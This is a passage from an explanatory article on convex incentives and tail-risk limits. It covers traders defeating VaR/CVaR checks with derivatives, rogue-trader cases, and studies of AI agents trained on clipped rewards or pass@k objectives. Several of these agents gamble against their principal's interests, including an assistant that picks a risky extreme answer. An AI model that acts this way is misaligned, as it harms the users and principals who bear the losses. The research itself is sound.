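Research on S-shaped utility still often places the limit on final wealth. Zhu, Davey and Zheng do so in *S-shaped Utility Maximization with VaR Constraint and Partial Information* (2025), where the trader doesn't know the stock's expected return and has to learn it from prices. They find a critical level of starting wealth that determines whether the trader can meet the limit.

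An effective repeated limit amounts to a fixed position cap, so work on such caps is closer to the problem here. Dai, Kou and colleagues (2022), in *Nonconcave utility maximization with portfolio bounds*, developed a way to solve these problems when concavification fails because the trader may be unable to create the gamble that would reach the concave envelope, as with the digital option above. *Non-Concave Utility Maximization with Transaction Costs* (2023) proved that transaction costs can also rule out concavification.

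Under position caps, a trader may short a stock even though its expected return is above the riskless rate. A presentation of *Non-Concave Utility Maximization without the Concavification Principle* (Qian, Dai and colleagues) gives the example of a trader who can invest up to 100% of wealth in a stock or sell short up to 200%. When behind, this trader may choose the short position. It loses money on average but allows twice the volatility of the largest long position, and a trader on the convex part of the utility curve values volatility for its own sake. Traders also change their risk-taking before they reach a cap, because they expect it to restrict them later.

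The formula for a repeated CVaR limit largely avoids the first problem because it sets a higher cap on owning a stock with a positive excess return than on shorting it, as with the caps of 4.7 and 4.0 above. The trader can therefore get the most volatility without betting against the stock. A firm that sets its caps by hand could create the problem by accident, for example by banning borrowing but permitting short sales.

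### How derivatives defeat repeated checks

A trader who can buy and sell any derivative can hold the digital option itself instead of copying it with stock. The huge stock purchases that the cap would have blocked then never appear in the trader's account. The risk manager sees only the distribution of the option's payoff, and the position passes if the chance of disaster is small enough at the moment of the check.

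Repeated checks can detect a rise in that chance. Suppose the trader with 1,100 contracts sees the stock fall by 5% on the first day. The probability of disaster rises from 0.01% to about 0.037%, and the CVaR over the rest of the year from 10 million to about 39 million. Under a limit of 10 million, the trader has to close the position, now worth about −2 million.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can escape by switching to a new option each time this happens. The trader sells insurance against an even rarer disaster and collects enough money to settle the old position. The new position meets the limit and is again almost certain to make a gain. If the stock rises far enough, the trader sells the option at a large profit and keeps the money in bonds. If it falls again, the trader repeats the switch.

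This resembles doubling a bet after each loss. The probability of needing another move is below some fixed number less than 1, so the trader almost certainly needs only finitely many. If that number is one half, the chance of needing ten or more moves is below 1 in 1,000. The published proof shows that, when the stock's expected return exceeds the riskless rate, a trader with limited liability can get as close as desired to the highest possible utility while passing every CVaR check.

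However, the amounts soon become absurd. After the 5% fall, the trader in the example has to raise about $2 million and still finance a gain of $1 million. At Black–Scholes prices with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the trader would have to sell cover against an event with a probability of about 1 in 120 million, and would lose about $13 trillion if it happened. As with a single digital option, a real trader could do this only if crash cover were far more overpriced than in Black–Scholes, or if the bank's model underestimated the chance of a crash.

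Armstrong and colleagues propose that firms restrain derivatives traders with the expected-utility floor described earlier. The floor would apply at every moment to the position's value at the end of the window. They also suggest stress tests, in which the manager calculates what a position would lose in a specified crash, however unlikely that crash is under the model. A stress test with a 40% fall in the stock would have shown a loss of $1,099 million on the trader's first position, before the market had moved.

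## Evidence from traders, funds and banks

In the mathematical models, a trader with convex incentives gambles while obeying the tail-risk limit and hiding nothing. The best-known trading disasters lend some support to the claim that convex incentives lead agents to gamble. They are poor evidence that agents do so while obeying a tail-risk limit, because the traders hid their positions or their firms let them break their limits.

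### Rogue traders and their limits

| Case | Limits in force | Loss | How the trades got past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | No overnight positions | £927 million | Secret account |
| Société Générale, 2008 | Net position of €125 million for the desk | €4.9 billion | Fictitious offsetting trades |
| UBS, 2011 | Net position of $50 million overnight, $100 million during the day | $2.3 billion | Fictitious trades and four open breaches |
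| JPMorgan, 2012 | VaR and four other measures | At least $6.2 billion | Open breaches, a raised limit and a new VaR model |

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that he had authority only to exploit price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have left the bank with no open position. He also had limits on his risk during the day and could hold no open positions overnight, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*. But Leeson bet on Japanese shares and bonds, and sold options that exposed the bank to unlimited losses. He kept these trades in a secret account and controlled the back office that processed the paperwork.

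When Chancellor Kenneth Clarke presented the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) to Parliament in July 1995, he said that the hidden losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed (Hansard, 1995). Closing the remaining positions added £100 million. Barings had recorded capital of only about £350 million. One would expect losses to grow this quickly if a trader were gambling to recover them, but the inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives.

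In January 2008 Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, built up a €49 billion bet on rising share indices, almost 400 times his desk's limit. The bank's internal inspectors found in *Mission Green* (2008) that his manager had checked the desk's net position against the limit satisfactorily. The check missed the bet because Kerviel had entered fictitious trades, 947 by the inspectors' count, that appeared to cancel the real ones.

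The inspectors concluded that Kerviel used the hidden positions to raise his official earnings and, with them, his potential bonus. He received €60,000 for 2006, then asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*. His payoff was convex because he could gain a bonus of a few hundred thousand euros while the bank bore a loss of billions. But pay does not explain everything he did. His trades made about €1.5 billion in 2007, yet he declared only €43 million, hiding most of a profit that might have made him look like a star trader.

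Managers at UBS knew about some of the limit breaches. Kweku Adoboli's London desk broke its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July 2011. The *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank £29.7 million and describes how managers responded. On one occasion, the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit while reminding it to ask permission before exceeding the limit. On two others, nobody took specific action. The desk's revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and its managers did not ask why. Adoboli hid the losing positions with fictitious trades, as Kerviel had done.

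All three banks limited the size or duration of positions, and none of these limits was a VaR or CVaR limit. The theory recommends position caps, among other limits, for traders in ordinary assets, provided that the risk manager can see the positions. The cases therefore reveal a weakness in surveillance that would have undermined a CVaR limit or a utility floor just as badly. By contrast, Armstrong and Brigo's *Rogue traders versus value-at-risk and expected shortfall* describes a theoretical rogue trader who doesn't need to deceive anyone.

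### JPMorgan's chief investment office

The JPMorgan case is closer to the theory because it involved a VaR limit. The bank's chief investment office invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits. A small group of its traders in London ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which held credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default or appear more likely to. In the first quarter of 2012, the traders tripled the portfolio's net notional size (the face value of its contracts after offsetting) from $51 billion to $157 billion.

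*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It describes how a portfolio at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office broke all five kinds of risk limit the office used: VaR, two measures of sensitivity to credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay), losses in stress tests, and stop-loss thresholds for losses already incurred. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of limits and advisory thresholds between January and April 2012. By April, one of the spread measures was more than 1,000% over its limit.

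Managers received reports of the breaches but did not make the traders reduce risk. In mid-January, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. A few days later, the office introduced a new VaR model that it had been preparing for some time, and its own VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions had not changed. The subcommittee found that the new model ended the breach and allowed the traders to take on much more risk.

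JPMorgan's internal task force examined the model in its January 2013 report on the losses. Staff ran the calculation through several spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the modeler had intended. The sum is twice the average, so the error probably halved the measured volatility. When the bank went back to the old model in May, it restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

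A CVaR limit using the same halved volatility would have been about as misleading. The bank also had a more alarming tail measure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which regulators require for some credit portfolios. It estimates the loss over a year at p = 0.1%. In late February, its estimate for the portfolio was $6.3 billion, close to the eventual total. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figures as "garbage", and the bank did not use them to restrict the traders.

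The portfolio lost $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. On 10 April, soon after newspapers had reported the size of the positions, it lost about $400 million in one day. The traders also concealed some of the losses. In mid-March, one trader's spreadsheet showed an official loss for the year of $161 million, which would have been $593 million if the traders had valued the positions at the midpoint of market prices, as they usually had before. Losses reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

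For part of this period, the office met its VaR limit while greatly enlarging a dangerous position, as the theory predicts. But it met the limit because of a faulty model, not because the traders had designed a payoff to fit under a correctly measured VaR, and it was breaking other limits at the same time. The case also involved other motives, since the bank had asked the office to reduce the capital its positions tied up, and the traders tried to do so by adding offsetting contracts instead of selling at a loss.

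### Risks that a limit does not count

A less famous UBS loss is better evidence that traders can build up extreme risk without breaking a VaR limit. In the years before the 2008 crisis, a UBS desk bought "super senior" securities, the slices of mortgage-backed investments that would be last to suffer losses. According to the bank's *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008), the desk typically bought protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses, because an analysis of past prices suggested losses would not exceed that. The bank's risk systems then treated the positions as fully hedged.

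The desk could therefore earn a steady return on a position with almost no measured VaR. UBS accumulated roughly $50 billion of super senior securities, some of them unhedged. It lost $18.7 billion on the US housing market in 2007, about half of it on these securities. UBS's bonuses made little allowance for the risk behind the profits. The payoff resembles the digital option in the CVaR theorem. But the traders may have believed that the hedge was enough, and UBS had badly underestimated the chance of a housing crash, so we can't tell from this case whether the traders gambled deliberately or shared the bank's mistake.

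Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina's *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (2015) provides more systematic evidence. American insurance companies must hold more capital against bonds in riskier rating categories, but the requirement is the same for every bond within a category. Becker and Ivashina compared the corporate bonds that insurers bought with those available. Insurers favored highly rated bonds overall, as the rules encourage, but within each category they favored those with the highest yields and the highest default risk according to market prices. The pattern was strongest at insurers with poor governance or little spare capital.

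These insurers complied with a risk rule while taking more of the risk it left out. The rule was a capital requirement based on credit ratings, though, and the extra risk was ordinary credit risk rather than the risk of a rare catastrophe. The study makes it more plausible that agents will exploit the gap between measured and actual risk, but it does not test how they respond to a limit on VaR or CVaR.

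Banks also have some control over how their VaR is measured. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, studied days on which large banks lost more than their reported VaR. At p = 1%, a correct model should produce two or three such days in 250 trading days. Banks had significantly more of these days in the quarter after their equity fell, which suggests that they had been underreporting their risk. A bank with little equity has less of its owners' money to lose, so limited liability gives it more reason to gamble. It also has more reason to avoid the extra capital that a higher VaR would require, and the study cannot fully separate these motives.

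### Futures traders after a bad morning

Studies of large groups of traders avoid the selection bias in the famous cases, which attract attention only because the gambles failed. In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (2005), Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway examined the 1998 trades of 426 people who traded Treasury bond futures for their own accounts on the Chicago Board of Trade. Traders who lost money in the morning were about 16% more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon than those who made money.

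The losing traders also bought at higher prices, and sold at lower prices, than those that had just prevailed. Other traders soon moved prices back, which suggests that the afternoon trades were attempts to recover the day's losses rather than responses to new information. S-shaped utility predicts this pattern. Limited liability doesn't explain it, because these traders were risking their own money.

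Researchers outside Chicago have found the opposite. In *The House Money Effect and Local Traders on the Sydney Futures Exchange* (2008), Alex Frino, Joel Grant and David Johnstone found that traders took more risk in the afternoon after a profitable morning. Yu-Jane Liu and colleagues found something similar for market makers in Taiwanese index options in *Prior Consequences and Subsequent Risk Taking* (2010). This may be because people gamble more readily with money they have just won. The Chicago finding therefore does not hold for professional traders in general, even though all three studies used actual trading records.

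### Fund managers competing for rank

Mutual fund managers face a convex payoff of another kind. Their companies usually earn a fixed percentage of the assets they manage, which gives no special reward for risk, but investors are quicker to put money into the year's best funds than to withdraw it from the worst. *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1997) estimated how investors respond to performance and found that funds changed the riskiness of their holdings toward the end of the year in the direction that investors' response encouraged.

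Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks tested for the same behavior in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. They ranked the funds by their results partway through the year. For each fund, they then divided the volatility of its monthly returns in the later part of the year by the volatility in the earlier part. A manager who gambles to catch up should have a high ratio. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility more than funds that were winning.

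The result depends on how often one measures returns. Half a year contains six monthly returns, too few for a reliable estimate of volatility. Jeffrey Busse's *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001) repeated the test with daily returns for 230 funds, and the difference between winners and losers disappeared. Busse traced the original finding to a bias in the monthly estimates, which arises because a fund's returns on successive days are correlated.

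Later work suggests that managers respond to the threat of dismissal as well as to the prospect of attracting money. *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking* (Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele, 2009) found that managers who were behind at mid-year tended to increase risk when few managers were losing their jobs. When the danger of dismissal was high, they reduced risk relative to the leaders. A manager who could be dismissed does not have a flat payoff below the target, so the manager's payoff need not be convex even if the fund's income is.

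### Hedge funds and incentive fees

Hedge fund managers have a payoff closer to the one in the models. They typically receive about 20% of the fund's profit and pay nothing toward a loss. In *Incentives and Risk Taking in Hedge Funds*, Roy Kouwenberg and William Ziemba (2007) calculated the best strategy for a manager with this contract and S-shaped utility. A higher fee led to a riskier strategy, but the effect was much smaller when at least 30% of the fund was the manager's own money. Kouwenberg and Ziemba also found that downside risk increased with the fee in actual hedge funds.

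An earlier study, *The Performance of Hedge Funds* by Carl Ackermann, Richard McEnally and David Ravenscraft (1999), found that funds with higher incentive fees performed better but did not have higher total volatility. Even a consistent correlation between fees and risk would be hard to interpret, since managers who already prefer risky strategies may choose contracts with high fees.

Following the same managers as their incentives change is more informative. Most hedge funds have a high-water mark, which means the manager can't collect an incentive fee until the fund has recovered its earlier losses. After a loss, the manager's fee resembles an option that pays only if the fund rises a long way, which should encourage a manager who thinks only about this year's fee to gamble. Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and James Park (2001) found in *Careers and Survival* that changes in volatility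 depended on how a fund ranked against others, not on its absolute performance, which determines the fee. They attributed this to reputation and noted that unusually volatile funds were more likely to close.

George Aragon and Vikram Nanda's *Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds* (2012) found that poorly performing funds tended to increase risk. The tendency was significantly weaker in funds with a high-water mark and in funds at little immediate risk of liquidation. Managers can earn fees in later years by recovering slowly, but this gives them a reason to be patient only if they expect the fund to survive. The one-year models in the earlier sections leave out the value of these future fees.

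The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim about gambling. Agents with convex pay sometimes take more risk after losses, especially when they expect little from the future, though concern for their jobs or savings can cancel the effect. But these studies mostly measure risk by volatility, and a manager following the strategy in the CVaR theorem would usually show very little of it. Such a manager makes a small, steady gain in almost every period, so the record looks safer than an ordinary fund's until the disaster occurs.

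### Lo's fund that sells disaster insurance

Andrew Lo constructed an example of such a record in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001). His imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, sells put options on the S&P 500 that pay the buyer only if the index falls more than about 7% below its level at the time of sale. The options last no more than three months, and the fund keeps selling new ones. Lo used market prices to calculate how the strategy would have performed from January 1992 to December 1999:

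| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |

The strategy requires no forecasts or stock picking, but an investor comparing Sharpe ratios would conclude that the manager had exceptional skill. The fund in effect sells insurance against a crash, and it has collected premiums through eight years without one like that of October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in a day. A VaR at p = 10% calculated from the 96 monthly returns would show no loss. CVaR would average the worst months, but none of them contains the kind of crash that would ruin the fund.

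A fund can build an impressive record even if the insurance it sells isn't overpriced. Suppose it sells insurance at fair value against an event that has a 4% chance of happening each year, and sells so much that the event would wipe it out. The fund earns about 4.2% more than the riskless rate in every year the event doesn't happen, and has a 66% chance of getting through ten years unharmed. But its average return before fees only equals the riskless rate, so if the manager takes a fifth of the profits, investors earn less than that rate on average.

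Lo also showed that the fund's holdings may not reveal the strategy. A manager can replicate the sold puts with stock alone, buying more as its price falls and selling as it rises. Someone who sees only the trades might mistake this for patiently buying shares when they are cheap.

Capital Decimation Partners is a hypothetical fund, so it shows that a performance record can hide tail risk, but not how many managers exploit this. Later research suggests that the pattern is common. In *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds* (2004), Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik found that the returns of many equity hedge funds resembled those from selling put options on the stock market. In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (2015), Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford compared the overall returns of hedge funds between 1996 and 2012 with those of simple strategies that sold S&P 500 puts,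 and could not reliably tell them apart.

Returns from normal years contain little information about the size of the loss in a crash, so a risk manager who estimates CVaR from those returns can approve a position far more dangerous than it appears. Neither study implies that the managers it examined were trying to deceive their investors. Selling crash insurance is a legitimate business, and the investors may have understood what they were buying.

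### The missing test of a CVaR limit

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a CVaR limit changes the behavior of agents with convex pay. Researchers would need data on how each trader's pay depends on results, and on the trader's risk limit and positions, as well as comparable traders without the limit. Such traders are hard to find. *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management*, a commentary on Armstrong and Brigo's work, reports that almost every financial institution with a risk management function sets its traders' limits by VaR or CVaR.

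A bank that moved some desks from VaR to CVaR limits before others would provide a useful comparison. The Basel reforms have not provided a clean one because they change how much capital a bank must hold, without necessarily changing the limits on individual traders.

Comparing the desks' profits and losses would reveal very little. If 100 traders each took a gamble with a 0.1% chance of disaster every year, there would be a 37% chance of no disasters in ten years. Researchers would have to examine the positions and calculate what each would lose in increasingly severe crashes. If the theory is right, traders under a CVaR limit should hold positions whose losses are concentrated in the rarest crashes, and the concentration should be greatest for traders whose bonuses are least exposed to losses.

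A laboratory experiment would be easier to arrange. Volunteers could earn a share of any gain, bear none of the loss, and choose from a wide range of gambles under a CVaR limit, a VaR limit or no limit. But if the volunteers avoided gambles with rare losses, as the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did, a CVaR limit could appear to work on them and still fail to restrain an optimizer without that caution.

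## How AI agents come to prefer gambles

Software that maximizes a score has no built-in caution about rare losses. Whether it gambles depends on how the score treats good and bad outcomes. Designers can unintentionally make a score convex, for example by ending a task when the agent runs out of resources, so further losses don't count, or by counting only the best of several attempts. Training can also affect how language models choose between safe and risky options.

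### Losses that end the task

When a trading program bankrupts its account, its trading and its record of profits and losses end, although the owner may still owe money. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyzed agents in this position. It started from the survival bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards and must stop for good if its budget reaches zero.

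Each reward R raises or lowers the budget b, which cannot fall below zero. The agent's score therefore contains a clipped reward,

max(−b, R).

If the budget b is 10, a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10. This is limited liability with the floor at −b. The clipped reward bends upward there, as the trader's bonus does at zero.

Running out of budget also costs the agent its future rewards. The value of holding budget b in round t is

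v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) v_{t+1}(b′),

where the sum covers every positive budget b′ that the agent may have in the next round. The first term encourages gambling because it leaves out losses beyond b. The second encourages survival, since an agent without a budget earns nothing more.

The paper's main example is an AI assistant that tries to keep a user satisfied. The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if it runs out. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant has these options:

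| Action | Possible rewards | True average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme, very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

Clipping turns both −20 and −100 into −10. The two answers then have the same best and worst results, but the extreme answer has better odds, so the assistant chooses it. For the user, the extreme answer is worth less than the moderate one and carries a 5% chance of losing 100. The table shows that the assistant prefers the extreme answer in the last round at any budget below 50.

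Clipping can also distort a tail-risk limit. At p = 5%, the true CVaR is 20 for the moderate answer and 100 for the extreme one, but a designer who calculates it from clipped rewards gets 10 for both. Even with the true rewards, a chance constraint that allows a 5% chance of any loss forbids the moderate answer but permits the extreme one.

### When caution gives way to gambling

Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that the agent's behavior depends on its budget and the number of rounds left. With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest true average, and it needs less budget to do this as the end approaches. With a small budget, it tends to choose whichever action is most likely to keep it going when many rounds are left, but when few are left it judges actions by their good outcomes alone, however bad the other outcomes are.

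They then solved the assistant problem exactly, working backward from the last round. Over short horizons, an assistant with a low budget gives the extreme answer. Somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds, it switches to asking for more detail, which builds the user's trust slowly. A problem with ten randomly generated actions produced a similar pattern.

The simplest experiment offers a choice of two coins. The silver coin always pays 1. The gold coin pays 10 or loses 10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero. A player with a budget of 1 and three rounds to go should still flip gold first, because the expected final budget is 6.88, compared with 6.50 after starting with silver. If a principal has to cover any debt, the player's best strategy leaves the two with a combined 1.25 on average, whereas flipping silver three times would leave them with 4.

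Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on this game. When the prompt allowed unlimited thinking time, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold for the first of three rounds. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, chose silver. The reasoning models switched to silver when the prompt told them to answer quickly, and all five models chose silver when the game had ten rounds.

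The researchers present these results as qualitative, and they are weak evidence of a preference for gambling because the prompt made gold the correct answer. It asked for the highest expected return and said that play would stop when the money ran out. The models' explanations also differed. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a lost flip as leaving zero, which is the clipped reward, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued that a win would leave more money for later rounds. The test does suggest that a model may gamble more as it gets better at calculating, if the rules of the task reward gambling.

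### Why a larger penalty does not help

Raising the penalty for a disaster beyond the agent's budget has no further effect. With a budget of 10, a penalty of 1,000 works the same as a penalty of 100, because the agent's score records a loss of 10 either way.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that a designer can instead raise the reward for safe outcomes, if some action leads only to outcomes that the dangerous action never produces. In the example, asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, which the extreme answer never does. Raising the reward for a neutral user from 1 to anything above 9 therefore stops the assistant from giving the extreme answer in the last round. But the assistant then asks for more detail, which is worth 1 to the user, instead of giving a moderate answer worth 7. Rewarding satisfaction more would not help, because the extreme answer is the most likely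 to satisfy the user.

A designer can also lengthen the agent's planning horizon. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value the agent expects from continuing, divided by the difference in survival probability between the safe and risky actions. If the safe action is only slightly safer, the horizon must grow a lot. But a long horizon can make an agent with a small budget too cautious, so it passes up rewards its principal would want.

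The problem depends on clipping, which is a decision about how to record losses. If the designer records the full loss of 100 in the final round, even though the task ends there, heavier penalties work again. The possibility of termination then makes the agent more careful, as long as it expects to earn something by continuing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that their model fits many AI agents, but a designer who can observe losses after a failure can include them.

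### Objectives that count the upper tail

Some designers want their agents to gamble. CVaR averages the worst share p of outcomes, and its mirror image averages the best share p:

upper CVaR_p(X) = min over c of {c + E[max(X − c, 0)]/p}.

At the threshold c that solves this problem, the agent maximizes the average of max(X − c, 0), the payoff of a trader with limited liability who shares in results above c and bears none of the shortfall below it.

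In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) developed a method for training agents on this objective and tested it in a small grid. The agent makes three moves, each to the right or down. Every cell along the top row pays 1, while every cell down the left side pays 1.5 or nothing with equal probability, an average of 0.75. Later rewards are slightly discounted, so the safe route along the top pays 2.99 in total. The riskiest route, down the left side, averages 2.24 but has a 1 in 8 chance of paying 4.49.

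For each value of p, the researchers trained the agent 30 times and tested each version over 200 episodes. When p was 10% or less, the agent took the riskiest route and received about 4.5 roughly one time in eight. At p = 25%, it visited the safe cells more often. This is because, ignoring the discount, two gambles followed by a certain 1 yield a total of 4 with a probability of 25%, so the best quarter of outcomes averages 4, compared with 3.75 for three gambles. When p was close to 100%, the agent averaged 2.6, below the 2.99 of the safe route, a shortfall the researchers attributed to approximation errors.

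At p = 1%, a single failed gamble puts the target out of reach. Every remaining action then has the same value to the agent, so it moved at random after a failure. It would do nothing to keep a poor result from becoming a terrible one, even if its principal cared about the difference.

### Training on the best of k attempts

Language models often get several attempts at a math or programming problem, and a program checks the answers. The usual measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For graded rewards, the equivalent is max@k, the average of the highest reward among k attempts.

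Both measures reward variety. For two attempts with rewards x and y,

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

Max@2, the expected value of the higher reward from two attempts, equals the average reward plus half the average gap between the two rewards, so if two strategies have the same average, the one with more varied results scores higher. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the expected best reward exceeds the average by 0.56σ with two attempts, 1.42σ with eight and 1.77σ with sixteen.

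When only the better of two attempts counts, rare disasters barely affect the score. The gamble in the bank example earned 10 million with probability 99% and lost 490 million otherwise, for an average of 5 million. The better of two independent attempts averages 9.95 million, while the safe strategy still gives 5 million. But if the bank had to bear the results of both attempts, it would face a 2% chance of losing 490 million at least once.

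*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows how to train a model directly on these measures. Its formula for estimating max@4 from eight attempts, for example, gives the best attempt half the weight and the worst three none, so the estimate stays the same however bad those three are.

They illustrate the effect with a toy problem. A model aims at a point on a line, and its shots scatter around that point with a standard deviation of 0.1. A shot that lands at x earns x² if x is between 0 and 1, and nothing if x is above 1. We calculate that a model with a single shot should aim at about 0.86 and will overshoot 8% of the time. With eight shots, it should aim at about 0.97, even though more than a third of them will earn nothing.

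Walder and Karkhanis also trained two open language models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, on mathematics, programming and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from which they used the easier part. The table compares ordinary training (k = 1) with training on the best of eight attempts (k = 8), showing the percentage of test problems solved:

| Model and task | One attempt, k = 1 | One attempt, k = 8 | Sixteen attempts, k = 1 | Sixteen attempts, k = 8 |
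|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma2, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma2, puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama3.1, puzzles | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, the model's success rate falls by 2 to 4 percentage points with one attempt and rises by 5 to 11 with sixteen. To see how this can happen, suppose method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%, but the model can't predict which method will work. Always using A solves 60%, however many attempts are allowed. Choosing a method at random for each attempt solves 50% with one attempt and 75% with two. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines why training on pass@k can reduce success on a single attempt.

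There was no trade-off on the puzzles. Ordinary training stalled because the model rarely found a correct answer to learn from, and the more varied attempts gave it more successes. Walder and Karkhanis also found that training with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterward could prevent the loss on single attempts.

### Risk-seeking policy gradients

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, pursued the same goal with a convex utility function. Instead of the average reward E[r], their method maximizes

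(1/β) log E[exp(βr)].

As β approaches zero, this approaches the average reward, and as β grows, it approaches the highest possible reward. For small β, it is approximately the average plus β/2 times the variance, so for a given average, more variance gives a higher value.

A policy gradient method adjusts a model to make some responses more likely and others less so, in proportion to a weight called the advantage. Here the advantage of a response with reward r is

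(1/β)(exp(βr)/E[exp(βr)] − 1).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 4. A single correct answer among 16 attempts gets a weight of 2.9, compared with 0.94 in ordinary training. A single wrong answer among 16 gets −0.25, compared with −0.94 in ordinary training. Under the formula, no response can get a weight below −1/β, however low its reward. This gives the model a form of limited liability, because a disaster discourages an action hardly more than an ordinary failure does.

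Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on a choice among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action had a reward of 1.0, but the model started out strongly favoring one with a reward of 0.6. It stayed stuck on that action after training with β below 4. The model found the best action when β was 4 or more, though very high values slowed learning. The researchers then trained five language models and tested them on six sets of math problems. The method consistently improved pass@k over ordinary training, and success on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

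In the test with 100 actions, the model learned to explore, not to prefer risky results. Each action had a fixed reward, so the action with the highest reward also had the highest average. If each action's reward varied, the same objective could favor a gamble over a safe action with a higher average, as upper CVaR did in the grid.

### When failed attempts cost nothing

Rewarding the best attempt makes sense when someone can identify it and discard the rest. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of a search for new matrix multiplication algorithms, where an exceptional result is very valuable and a bad one does no harm. A wrong proof is also harmless if a checker rejects it. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that reasoning systems often sample repeatedly, and that ordinary training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k or the diversity of answers. Training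 such systems on the best of k attempts brings their training in line with how people use them. *RSPO* (2025) trains models directly on pass@k and max@k.

The same objective becomes dangerous in two cases. If each attempt has real effects, such as placing a trade or deleting a file, the principal is harmed by every failure as well as helped by the best result. If the model gets only one attempt when deployed, no one can discard a bad result. In either case, max(x₁, …, x_k) no longer describes what the principal receives.

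The experiments by Walder and Karkhanis and by Jiang and colleagues used mathematics, programming and puzzles, where the worst a model could do was fail. They do not show that this training makes a model reckless in other tasks, such as managing money. The formulas predict more gambling only on the objective the model trains on.

### How language models choose between gambles

Researchers can test models' attitudes to risk by offering them gambles. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a November 2026 study by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, did this with nine models. It measured each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model values as much as a gamble. In the basic test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 by this method. Lower scores indicate caution, and higher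 scores indicate a preference for gambling.

Newer models tended to be closer to risk neutrality. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 came out at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Some models also changed their answers depending on who would receive the tokens:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
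| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
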